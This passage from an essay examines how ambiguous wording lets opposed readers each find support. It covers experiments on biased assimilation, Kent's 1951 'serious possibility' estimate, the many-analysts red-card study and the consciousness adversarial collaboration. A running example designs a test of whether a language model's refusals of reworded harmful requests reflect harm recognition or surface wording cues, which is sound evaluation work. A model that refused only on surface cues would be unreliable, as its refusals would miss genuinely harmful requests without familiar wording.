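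These senders couldn't send a message that each receiver would read as he liked, because "Heads" and "Tails" mean the same thing to everyone. The receivers also didn't favour either side of the coin. In the mutual discipline game, the sender earned 30 points if both receivers acted on the truth. She would have earned 40 if each had already leaned towards the action she preferred for him and had taken it after an empty message. The experiment couldn't show whether senders would stop telling the truth to earn the extra 10 points.

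*Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, by Li and Peeters, reports another experiment that has two receivers but also leaves out opposed readers. The sender represents an established firm that wants both receivers, who are potential competitors, to underestimate demand. Her messages nevertheless conveyed truthful information, and the receivers picked it up.

*Ignorance is Bliss* (Agranov and Schotter, 2012) came closer to combining ambiguous words with a divided audience. In the experiment, an announcer addressed players who all wanted to coordinate but disagreed about which outcome to coordinate on, because some would earn more than others. Agranov and Schotter found that ambiguous or vague announcements could help because they hid this inequality. However, the announcer wanted the whole group to do well, and the announcements did not work by convincing each player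 that the announcer was on their side.

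## Experiments on opposed readers of the same report

Unlike the receivers in these experiments, camps A and B each have a favourite hypothesis to defend. Psychologists have long studied how such readers treat evidence. If even a perfectly clear report would make both camps feel vindicated, we can't blame the wording of an equivocal report for having the same effect.

### Two plain studies of the death penalty

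In the best-known experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates, then picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment (*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, 1979). Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

Both studies stated a clear conclusion. In one, eight out of ten pairs of neighbouring states had more murders in the state with the death penalty, and the researchers concluded that the death penalty doesn't deter murderers. Critics objected that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite, and the researchers replied with a new set of pairs that gave much the same result. Guess and Coppock (2020) later reused these materials, with minor updates, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

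The students rated how well each study had been done and how much the reading had changed their view, on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got a similar pattern.

| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
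| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Each group thought more highly of the study that supported its view, which Lord and colleagues call biased assimilation. After reading the same two studies, each group also reported holding its original view more strongly, which they call attitude polarization. Presumably almost everyone understood what both studies had concluded.

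In the 1979 experiment, both groups of students reported moving in the direction of each study after seeing only a summary of its results, then moving apart after reading about its methods and the criticisms of it. In the replication, the groups had already begun to diverge after the summary, so this detail may not be reliable. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reported two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for refutations and consequently judged those arguments weaker. An honest author who describes exactly how she reworded the harmful requests may therefore give camp B more to object to.

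### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues relied on students' own estimates of how much a report had changed their minds, and such estimates can be wrong. Other researchers have since asked for opinions before and after the reading and calculated the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did this has found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find polarization on capital punishment, but in the changes that people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent, and that some apparent polarization is people without a firm view adopting a moderate one.

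The original experiment also had no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock supplied one by giving nearly 700 people two reports each, chosen at random from reports that found deterrence, found none or were inconclusive. People who read two reports that found deterrence ended up believing in it about one point more on a seven-point scale than people who read two that found none. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

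They ran two further experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, with more than 3,000 participants in total. Of the 24 effects they estimated across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, although fewer than half were statistically significant. A few people can move the wrong way even when the average moves the right way. In the minimum wage experiment, opinions were more spread out after one pairing of opposed videos than after neutral videos. This may be because some viewers moved the wrong way, or just because some moved further than others.

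Of the reports in these experiments, the inconclusive ones are most like the honest conclusion about the refusal experiment. The two camps didn't move apart after reading them. Both believed in deterrence about 0.3 points less after two inconclusive reports than after one report on each side, though only the opponents' difference was clearly more than chance. Readers may have taken "no conclusive pattern" as mild evidence against deterrence, which is fairly reasonable, since a strong deterrent would probably have produced a pattern.

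These findings suggest that opposed readers of a clear report disagree about its quality much more readily than their beliefs move apart in response to it. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) gives a formal model of both biased and unbiased learning, and Guess and Coppock cite it for the point that people can learn from a study they rate poorly. Unfortunately, an endorsement reward rises with the ratings. Suppose the author tests the language model on harmful requests without the usual cues, gets a decisive result for H1 and reports it plainly. Camp B might move a long way towards H1 and still rate the paper poorly, which would give it a poor bridging score.

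Researchers also dispute whether uneven ratings are a sign of bias. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even polarization is compatible with unbiased evaluation, as the example of the two chess spectators suggested. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* reviews studies of a divided public and finds that they fit two explanations equally well. People may reject facts that contradict their beliefs, or they may want the truth but disagree about which evidence is credible.

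### A clear version as the control

Before blaming the author for readers disagreeing about the report, the tester needs to know how the same readers would have reacted to a clear report of the same evidence.

For the refusal experiment, she could randomly give half of each camp a report with the equivocal conclusion and the other half the same report with the honest one. She would then ask everyone which hypothesis the author thinks the result favours. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

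| Version | Camp A: "the author favours H1" | Camp B: "the author favours H1" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocal | 70% | 15% | 55 points |
| Honest | 35% | 20% | 15 points |

In the second row, these readers differ by 15 points even over a conclusion that names both hypotheses and calls them nearly tied, so the wording accounts for about 40 of the 55 points. Without that row, a critic might blame the author for the whole gap. If the honest version produced a gap of 50 points, the tester should suspect the readers, or something in the methods section, before accusing the author.

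She should ask readers more than whether the report strengthened their own view, because Lord's students said yes to a similar question after reading two plainly worded studies that contradicted each other. She should also have different people judge the two versions, since anyone who has read the honest conclusion will find it hard to forget when reading the other.

### What ambiguity adds

A numerical range is a convenient way to study ambiguity because it leaves one thing open, the relative likelihood of the values within it. If a forecast puts warming "between 2 and 6 degrees", a reader might assume that every value is equally likely, that 4 degrees is the most likely, or even that the extremes are. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found in three studies that these assumptions vary substantially from person to person. According to the European Food Safety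 Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers without further clues split fairly evenly between the first two assumptions, and only a small percentage made the third.

In two more studies, *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017) found that people fill this gap in a way that suits them. Readers' motivations and worldviews affected which values they thought likely, even after the researchers allowed for skill with numbers and general reasoning ability. The effect shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, and the food safety guidance reports that a graph of the distribution eliminated it in one instance. This is some of the best evidence that ambiguity itself does damage, since clarifying the range was enough to reduce the slant.

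The camps' different assumptions about the rewording gave likelihood ratios of 3 and 7/9. A careful, honest author might therefore report that the ratio lies "between 0.8 and 3", but camp A could still settle on the upper end and camp B on the lower. To prevent that, she could add her own best estimate of 4/3.

Keating and Fan (2024), in *Ambiguity Undermines Persuasive Effectiveness*, tested the related prediction that people who care deeply about a topic resist an unwelcome message less when it is unambiguous. In the first experiment, they gave 112 students a message about drinking on campus. In the second, they gave 591 American adults a message about either wearing masks on public transport or banning assault weapons. The less ambiguous messages claimed expert agreement and said that a measure "helps", while the more ambiguous ones mentioned a lack of consensus and said that it "can help".

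Greater ambiguity largely failed to make committed readers more defensive in the way the theory predicted, but it made readers in general less receptive. In the second experiment, they mentally argued against the message more (3.1 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale) and rated the source as less expert (4.9 against 5.4). But most of them already agreed with the message, so the experiment included few opponents. Keating and Fan also made these overall comparisons only after their planned tests.

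The two sets of results don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of statement. A bare range lets each reader choose an interpretation, while "many experts believe" doesn't offer camps A and B a reading each and is closer to an admission of uncertainty. Keating and Fan's readers penalized that kind of admission, which an honest author has to make. The phrase "consistent with meaningful generalization" mentions no disagreement and might escape the penalty, which makes it more plausible that raters would prefer the equivocal conclusion to the honest one. But *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the limited research and found some evidence that admitting uncertainty needn't put audiences off, with effects that vary between people and formats.

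### Agreeing on words

Clearer wording seems to help, so one option is to ask authors to use standard words for degrees of confidence. This works only if readers attach similar meanings to those words. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what percentage chance they associated with each of 41 expressions. He counted an expression as having a consensus meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

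| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of their most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 75% | 90% | 86% |
| "may" | 50% | 73% | not asked |
| "suggests" | 60% | 58% | not asked |
| "possibly" | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| "indicates that" | 70% | 51% | not asked |
| "serious possibility" | 60% | 49% | 55% |

Readers agree fairly well on what "probably" means, but not on "suggests" and "indicates", two verbs that scientists often use. The analysts' answers for "serious possibility", a phrase that had already caused confusion in a 1951 intelligence estimate, clustered around two separate values. Words for size did even worse, with about a third of respondents refusing to put a figure on "significant" or "substantial" and nearly half refusing for "considerable". The equivocal author's "meaningful" probably belongs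 with these words for size.

The survey was informal, and Wark warned that office politics or misunderstandings could have affected the answers. It measured how widely readings vary, not whether they vary to suit the reader. Policy officers did consistently give lower figures than analysts. For "highly likely", the most common answers were 80% and 90%.

Even if everyone understood "probably" the same way, it would be a poor word for reporting the refusal experiment. Camp A should end up 80% confident in H1 and camp B 31% confident, so "H1 is probably true" would be right for camp A and wrong for camp B. A likelihood ratio is more promising because the author can give both camps the same one.

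### Giving readers the ratio

Numbers leave less room for interpretation than words do, and readers can respond sensibly even to a range of probabilities. In three studies, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic found that readers of mock forecasts were sensitive to the uncertainty that such a range conveyed (*The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts*).

Skill with numbers doesn't guarantee a fair reading, though. In *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024), the link between numeracy and how people read data depended on whether they agreed with what the data conveyed, both in a problem about crime and in a politically neutral one about a rash. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) found that more numerate people made smaller errors overall, but that their errors were just as biased towards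 their own attitudes as other people's were. Researchers in camps A and B are presumably more numerate than most people, but on this evidence their readings might still be biased towards their own views.

People can misread likelihood ratios, which forensic scientists use to tell a court how much more probable a finding is if the suspect left a trace than if somebody else did. In 2013, the psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues described a "weak evidence effect", in which people take forensic testimony that weakly supports a hypothesis as evidence against it. One possible reason is that listeners expect an expert to offer her best evidence, so if it gives only slight support, they may infer that the case is poor.

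Readers may make this mistake with the honest author's report, because a ratio of 4/3 is very weak support for H1. Suppose they took the result to favour H2 by 4 to 3. Camp A's confidence in H1 would fall from 75% to 69%, and camp B's from 25% to 20%, when both should have risen. Since the camps would still move in the same direction, a tester who looked only for polarization would miss the error. Asking readers to restate the result would catch it, because both camps would name the wrong hypothesis.

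Readers might also confuse the ratio with the odds on the hypotheses. They would then take "The result is 4/3 times as probable if H1 is true" to mean "H1 is 4/3 times as probable as H2", or 57% against 43%. If everyone in both camps made this mistake, they would all end up 57% confident in H1. They would agree because they had discarded what they believed before the experiment, though the agreement would look like the result of clear communication.

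An author can guard against both errors by including a worked example, such as "This result slightly favours H1. A reader who was 50% confident in H1 should now be about 57% confident, and one who was 25% confident should now be about 31% confident." Two starting points are better than one because the second makes it obvious that 57% isn't the answer for everyone.

None of the experiments described here gave a likelihood ratio to rival research camps. Their participants were students, members of the public and government staff, and most of the topics were ones people hold political opinions about. Researchers may understand a ratio better than these readers did, but they may also have more at stake, such as a career spent defending H2. Experiments have yet to test whether researchers would restate the ratio correctly, whether the worked example would help, and whether they would approve of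 a text that moved them only from 25% to 31%.

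## Two records of wording that hid a disagreement

Experts outside the laboratory have endorsed an ambiguous sentence without noticing that they disagreed. One case is on record because a reader happened to ask what the sentence meant.

### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, NIE 29-51, of how likely an invasion of Yugoslavia was that year. They were worried because the Soviet Union's satellite states had been making military preparations. NIE 29-51 said that the agencies couldn't determine which course the Kremlin was likely to adopt, but that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

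This phrase wasn't chosen hastily. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft under the Board of National Estimates, and a committee of agency representatives, chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence, had revised and approved the final text.

Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he spoke a few days later with the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. The Staff were probably the estimate's most important readers. The chairman asked what odds the Board had meant by "serious possibility". Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

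Kent then asked the other Board members what odds of an attack they'd had in mind when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, so members who had approved the same sentence disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not.

Kent writes that this failure within the Board shook him more than the failure to communicate with readers. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in about five months, and he wondered whether the members had only seemed to agree on the others too.

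In Kent's account, nobody set out to mislead anyone, and each member apparently thought the sentence expressed his own view. But Kent also says that analysts facing a difficult estimate look, "consciously or subconsciously", for an expression that sounds definite but relieves them of responsibility, and he gives "serious possibility" as an example.

The equivocation was strategic in the sense defined earlier if the phrase won approval because the members read it differently. That is plausible, since a figure of 65% would probably have started an argument with the member who was thinking of 20%. But Kent doesn't mention anyone proposing a clearer wording and meeting resistance, so we can't tell from his account.

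### Kent's remedy

Kent and a colleague on the Board, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They listed 11 expressions and attached odds to each, but found the distinctions finer than the evidence could justify. They then started from the numbers and kept only five levels of probability.

| Expression | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 93% | 6 points |
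| "Probable" | 75% | 12 points |
| "Chances about even" | 50% | 10 points |
| "Probably not" | 30% | 10 points |
| "Almost certainly not" | 7% | 5 points |

With this chart, Kent would have had to call the attack "probable" and the most sceptical member would have had to write "probably not". They would have discovered their disagreement before publishing.

Kent and Foster reserved "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds analysts couldn't estimate. They also banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility". An author writing up the refusal experiment similarly needs to distinguish a finding, such as "the result is almost as probable under H2 as under H1", from an admission that she can't say how probable it is under H2.

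Some of Kent's colleagues pasted the chart on their office walls, and a few wanted it printed inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it or never found out what it was about. The most serious opposition came from colleagues he calls the "poets". One of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the author conveys it. Kent admitted that this was true.

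The vocabulary was also hard to enforce, because senior officials revised the final drafts and nobody was in a position to tell them which synonyms they could use. Kent gave up on getting everyone to agree and settled for persuading colleagues one at a time.

He also describes pressure against admitting that the evidence is undecided. By convention, analysts couldn't write that something was impossible to estimate. If they tried, the officials who had requested the estimate would ask what the analysts were paid for, or threaten to get an answer from people who knew less. Analysts sometimes responded by labelling a document "assumptions" instead of an estimate. In one such document, they had a warning printed in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text.

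### Twenty-nine answers about red cards

Ambiguity can also make people appear to disagree more than they do. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams of researchers whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team had the same data on 2,053 professional players and the referees they had met during their careers. Two people who didn't know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

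The teams reported their results as odds ratios, or the organisers converted them to odds ratios. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for a player with very dark skin than for one with very light skin. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship, and nine found no significant relationship.

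The range makes the teams look further apart than most were. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were extremely imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the second ran from 0.11 to 78.66), and the next highest was 1.71. No team found a significant negative relationship.

The obvious explanations didn't account for the spread. The team leaders' initial beliefs didn't significantly predict their results. Results varied about as much among more expert teams as among less expert ones, and about as much among analyses that other teams rated highly as among those they rated poorly. However, the teams took 21 different combinations of other player and referee characteristics into account. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that reasonable but subjective choices can strongly affect results, even when the question is clear.

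### Was the question clear?

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl (2021) argued that it wasn't. From the teams' reports, they identified at least four interpretations:

- Do players with darker skin get more red cards, whatever the reason?
- Do referees treat them differently from otherwise similar players?
- Which factors best predict red cards, and is skin tone one of them?
- What new or unexpected patterns can unusual methods find in the data?

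The first two questions can have different correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders get six red cards per thousand games and attackers get two, regardless of skin tone. If 75% of the darker-skinned players and 50% of the lighter-skinned players are defenders, and the rest are attackers, darker-skinned players get five red cards per thousand games and lighter-skinned players get four. A team that answers the first question will report a difference of 25%, while a team that answers the second will compare players in the same position and report no difference.

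Silberzahn and colleagues themselves worded the question in several ways. In one place they ask whether skin tone correlates with referees' decisions, which suggests the first interpretation. But when they surveyed the team leaders about their beliefs, they asked whether referees "tend to give more red cards to dark-skinned players", which is easier to read as a question about bias.

Auspurg and Brüderl chose the second question and ran 486 versions of the analysis to find out how much results would vary with a single clear question. The versions differed, for example, in whether and how they adjusted for age, height and position.

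| | 29 teams | 486 analyses of one question |
|---|---|---|
| Median odds ratio | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Statistically significant | 69% | 68% |

The large fall in the standard deviation supports their argument less than it seems to, because most of the fall comes from the two extreme teams. Without those two teams, the standard deviation of the teams' estimates is only about 0.18. The share of significant results hardly changed, so researchers who cared mainly about significance could have disagreed just as often.

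Some of the 486 analyses adjust for almost nothing, and Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledge that the simplest of these answers the first question. All 486 estimates fall within a narrow range, so confusing the first question with the second can't have changed the answer much in these data. The other two interpretations and the teams' statistical methods may have mattered more.

The most direct evidence comes from ten teams that Auspurg and Brüderl were certain had asked the second question. These teams' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10, which suggests that a shared question brings results closer together. But the group is small, and Auspurg and Brüderl picked it out after the results were known. They couldn't classify all the teams confidently because most hadn't explicitly stated a research question. They make a good case that the question was ambiguous, but a weaker one that this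 ambiguity was the main reason for the spread.

Some of the disagreement was about the evidence. Several teams had adjusted for a player's club or league, although the data recorded these at only one moment in careers that often lasted years. One analyst, Daniel Molden, argued that this was a serious mistake rather than a defensible choice. Asking a clearer question wouldn't have ended that argument because, as Frankenhuis and colleagues point out, scientists with a clear theory may still disagree about how best to measure a concept in it.

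I have found one public reaction from an organiser of the original project.

Brian Nosek shared the reanalysis on Twitter and, according to Altmetric's record of his post, described it as a critique of "interpretations" of the paper. He may have meant that it criticized what other people had concluded from the study. Another commenter thought the reanalysis changed nothing, because the original point was that results depend on how a question is turned into an analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues had indeed written that translating the question into statistical models involved many assumptions, though they also called the question clear.

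Auspurg and Brüderl removed the ambiguity from the question, but the evidence still couldn't settle the answer. They doubted that their own median of 1.28 reflected bias by referees. The data didn't show how many minutes each player spent on the pitch or how often he committed fouls, and adjusting for a missing factor only weakly related to skin tone and red cards could have made the result insignificant.

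Most of the original analysts had reached a similar position. In the final survey, 78% agreed that "the effect is positive and the mechanism is unknown", while agreement that referee bias probably caused the effect averaged only 3.4 on a seven-point scale. The first statement resembles the honest conclusion about the refusal experiment, since it reports a result and leaves the explanation open. But some analysts may have taken "effect" to mean a correlation and others a causal influence.

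### False agreement and false disagreement

Ambiguity made the Board members look more united than they were, because they approved one sentence while holding different views. It had the opposite effect for the football teams, whose answers differed partly because they were answering different questions.

Both mistakes could affect a bridging score. If camps A and B each find their own view in "the role of context", the score will be too high. If raters have to say whether the refusals "generalized", the camps could give a report opposite ratings even if they agree on every fact about the experiment. Camp A might answer no because nobody has tested the model without the usual cues, and camp B might answer yes because the model refused most of the reworded requests.

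The restatement test would probably have exposed both problems. The Board members could have written down their odds before approving the sentence, and each football team could have stated which result would make its answer "no" before seeing the data.

Kent's essay is good evidence that experts can approve a sentence without sharing an estimate, but weaker evidence of why. He was writing from memory almost fourteen years later, and some members may not have settled on any odds until he asked. He also asked only for their odds, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement was about Yugoslavia and how much was about the meaning of "serious possibility".

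The football study is much better documented. The data, the teams' reports and their emails are public, so other researchers can check the competing explanations, as Auspurg and Brüderl did. But the study covers only one question and one data set, and Silberzahn and colleagues call it a case example whose generalizability is untested.

Both cases are well known, and included here, because something went wrong, so they don't show how often ambiguity misleads people in this way. If the chairman hadn't asked his question, NIE 29-51 might have passed for an ordinary case of expert agreement. We don't know how many other estimates did, and Kent never reports whether the previous 28 had the same defect. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to choose a sample of jointly approved statements without knowing which were ambiguous, then ask the people who approved them what they had meant.

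## Naming the rival readings and the observations that would separate them

Kent discovered the Board's disagreement only by asking each member for a number. An author can save readers that trouble by giving a number with each claim in the conclusion.

### What an explicit conclusion contains

The honest conclusion about the refusal experiment names both hypotheses and proposes a test, but it leaves out the likelihood ratio and the assumptions behind it. A fully explicit version might read:

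> The model refused 90% of the reworded requests. It may have learned to recognise harm (H1), or it may have learned cues in the wording, and enough of them survived the rewording to trigger refusals (H2). We put the probability of a refusal rate this high at 0.8 under H1 and 0.6 under H2, so the result favours H1 by a factor of 4/3. These figures assume that the rewording was as likely to leave most of the cues in place as to remove them. To separate the hypotheses, we suggest sending the model harmful requests that contain none of the usual cues. The probability that it refuses at least 80% of them is 0.9 under H1 and 0.1 under H2.

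This is more than twice as long as the honest text, but each part does some work.

| Part | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The result | Readers argue about what the model did |
| The rival hypotheses, in words their holders accept | Each camp supplies its own meaning for "generalization" |
| The likelihood ratio | Camp A takes "consistent with" to mean strong support |
| The assumptions behind the ratio | A camp that gets a different ratio can't tell where it parted from the author |
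| A separating observation | Nobody knows what evidence would settle the question |
| What each rival predicts for it | Both camps claim the new result as their own |

Stating a hypothesis in words its holders accept can be difficult. Camp B wouldn't recognise its view in "the model memorised a list of banned words". If a later test ruled out such a list, the author could announce that H2 had failed, although camp B's claim covers many other kinds of cue.

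Sometimes an author has no observation to offer that would separate the rival readings, as with Newton's two universes. She should say so, because readers might otherwise assume that more data will settle the matter.

### The test in the refusal example

A separating observation is a possible result whose probability differs clearly between the rival hypotheses. A refusal rate of at least 80% on the requests without cues has a probability of 0.9 under H1 and 0.1 under H2, so it would favour H1 by a factor of 9. A lower rate would favour H2 by the same factor.

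| Confidence in H1 | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| After the original experiment | 80% | 31% |
| If the model then refuses at least 80% | 97% | 80% |
| If it refuses fewer than 80% | 31% | 5% |

Either result would put both camps on the same side of 50%. Repeating the original experiment would be slower. Even if every repetition counted as independent evidence, it would take eight to favour H1 as strongly as this one test could.

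The camps also disagree about what the test will show, so they could bet on the result. Camp A should assign a probability of 74% to a refusal rate of at least 80%, and camp B should assign it about 35%.

Camps that had read the equivocal report would start the test 92% and 8% confident in H1. A high refusal rate would raise their confidence to 99% and 43%, which would still leave them on opposite sides of 50% because the result would first have to offset the divergence the report caused.

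The 80% threshold is convenient but crude, because refusal rates of 75% and 5% would both count as the opposite result, though 5% is much stronger evidence against H1. The author could instead give probabilities for three ranges. Suppose a rate between 40% and 80% has a probability of 0.08 under H1 and 0.3 under H2, and a rate below 40% has a probability of 0.02 under H1 and 0.6 under H2. The middle range would then favour H2 by a factor of 3.75, and the bottom range by a factor of 30.

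The factor of 9 also depends on the requests really containing no cues. Suppose camp B thinks there is a 30% chance that the testers overlooked some, in which case H2 would predict a high refusal rate with a probability of 0.9. The overall probability of that result under H2 is then

$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34,$$

and the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.6. The developers can avoid much of this loss by letting camp B inspect the requests before the model sees them. Camp B could still claim afterwards that it had missed a cue, but it would be criticising its own inspection.

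The test can't separate H1 from H3, the hypothesis that the model refuses almost everything, because both predict refusal. The developers could add harmless requests that contain the usual cues, such as a question about how hospitals treat cyanide poisoning. H1 predicts that the model will answer these, while H2 and H3 predict that it will refuse. Each hypothesis then predicts a different pair of results.

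### From crucial experiments to adversarial collaboration

The best-known modern argument for working this way is *Strong inference* (1964), by the biophysicist John R. Platt. He told scientists to devise alternative hypotheses, then a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes would each, "as nearly as possible", exclude at least one of them. After a clean result, they should divide the surviving hypotheses into finer ones and start again. Platt compared this to climbing a tree and choosing a branch at each fork. He credited the method to Francis Bacon and thought scientists differed mainly in how systematically they applied it.

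He also proposed a quick check, in a passage reproduced in Idiolect's *But sir, what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?* (2016). Anyone who hears a theory can ask what experiment could disprove it, and anyone who hears about an experiment can ask which hypothesis it disproves. The equivocal author can't answer either question. The honest author has to admit that her experiment disproved neither H1 nor H2, but she can name an experiment that might disprove one of them.

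Platt's article has influenced fields from ecology to psychology, according to *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, but critics have objected to its history, its philosophy and its idealized picture of certain sciences. "Exclusion" is too strong a word for the refusal experiment. Even a likelihood ratio of 9 leaves camp B with a 20% doubt about H1, and a camp can usually blame an auxiliary assumption instead of its hypothesis (Duhem's problem).

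A scientist who follows Platt's steps alone may also choose an experiment that suits her favourite theory. There is evidence of this in research on consciousness. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes how Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 experiments and could largely predict which theory each would support from its design alone.

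In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with opposing views design the experiment together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came up with the approach while settling a theoretical dispute with his colleague and wife, Anne Treisman, and later coined the term. But he didn't expect it to convert anyone. He warned the leaders of the consciousness project that adversaries faced with an inconvenient result become 15 IQ points cleverer at explaining it away.

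### Two theories of consciousness

The project compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), developed chiefly by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters think this network is mostly at the back of the brain.

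Supporters of both theories met neutral researchers at a workshop in Seattle in March 2018 and spent the next nine months working out predictions. They also hoped to test a third family, higher-order theories, but couldn't find predictions that differed enough from GNWT's, so they left those theories to another project.

The Cogitate Consortium had the adversaries agree beforehand on which outcomes would support or challenge their theories. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Dehaene and Tononi were both co-authors, so neither could easily say later that somebody else had misdescribed his theory.

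*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the first experiment. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. They had to press a button when they saw either of two targets, such as a particular face. Most images required no response, so the researchers could study what happens when people simply see something.

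Of the participants, 120 had fMRI scans, which track blood flow, and 102 had MEG, which detects magnetic fields from brain activity. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For fMRI and MEG, they refined their methods on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

| Question | Theory | Prediction | Result |
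|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | IIT | Mostly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | Supported |
| | GNWT | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Found for the type of image, but hardly at all for its orientation |
| What happens while the image stays in view? | IIT | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image does | Supported for the type of image, but not for orientation |
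| | GNWT | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it disappears | Found only when the image appeared |
| Which regions synchronize? | IIT | Regions within the back of the brain, for as long as the image is in view | Not found |
| | GNWT | The prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to particular types of image, briefly | Not found with the planned measure, but found with an exploratory one |

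To locate information, the teams trained software to identify what a person was looking at from their brain activity. With data from the implanted electrodes, the software distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using the back of the brain and about 70% using the prefrontal cortex, against a chance level of 50% for both. For the orientation of a face, accuracy using the prefrontal cortex was above chance only in MEG, at 35% against a chance level of 33%. That signal might have leaked from elsewhere.

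The missing second ignition was the most serious problem for GNWT. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of activity at both the start and the end. The same analysis found this pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. The most serious problem for IIT was the missing synchronization, but this result is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to the prediction.

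### How the camps read the results

The consortium first presented these results in June 2023 at a public event in New York, using a chart of green and red marks. IIT got slightly more green marks, and the audience reacted as if it had won. Melanie Boly, who supports IIT, told them the results corroborated its claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. Dehaene said he was happy too. He thought the important question was whether images that required no response would cause ignition at the front of the brain, and they had.

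Both also had explanations for their failures. Boly suggested that the electrodes had sampled too little of the brain to detect sustained synchronization. Dehaene suspected that participants' minds had wandered before the image disappeared, so they didn't notice it go. Kahneman had predicted this sort of response, and Dehaene joked on stage about following his advice.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch was the only person who conceded anything that evening. He admitted losing a bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would identify the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years. The loss may have been easier to admit because it didn't require him to give up a theory.

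Other researchers questioned what the test could show. Quanta Magazine reports that the psychologist Olivia Carter thought the theories were about different things, one about experience itself and the other about attention and working memory. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that evidence locating consciousness in the back of the brain doesn't specifically favour IIT, since other theories also place it there. The refusal test without harmless requests has the same weakness, because a high refusal rate would fit H3 as well as H1.

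The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*, said it had been clear that no single experiment would decisively refute either theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* draws a lesson more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's impasse to the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. If both theories depend on that assumption, an experiment designed only to separate them won't test it.

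### What agreeing in advance prevented

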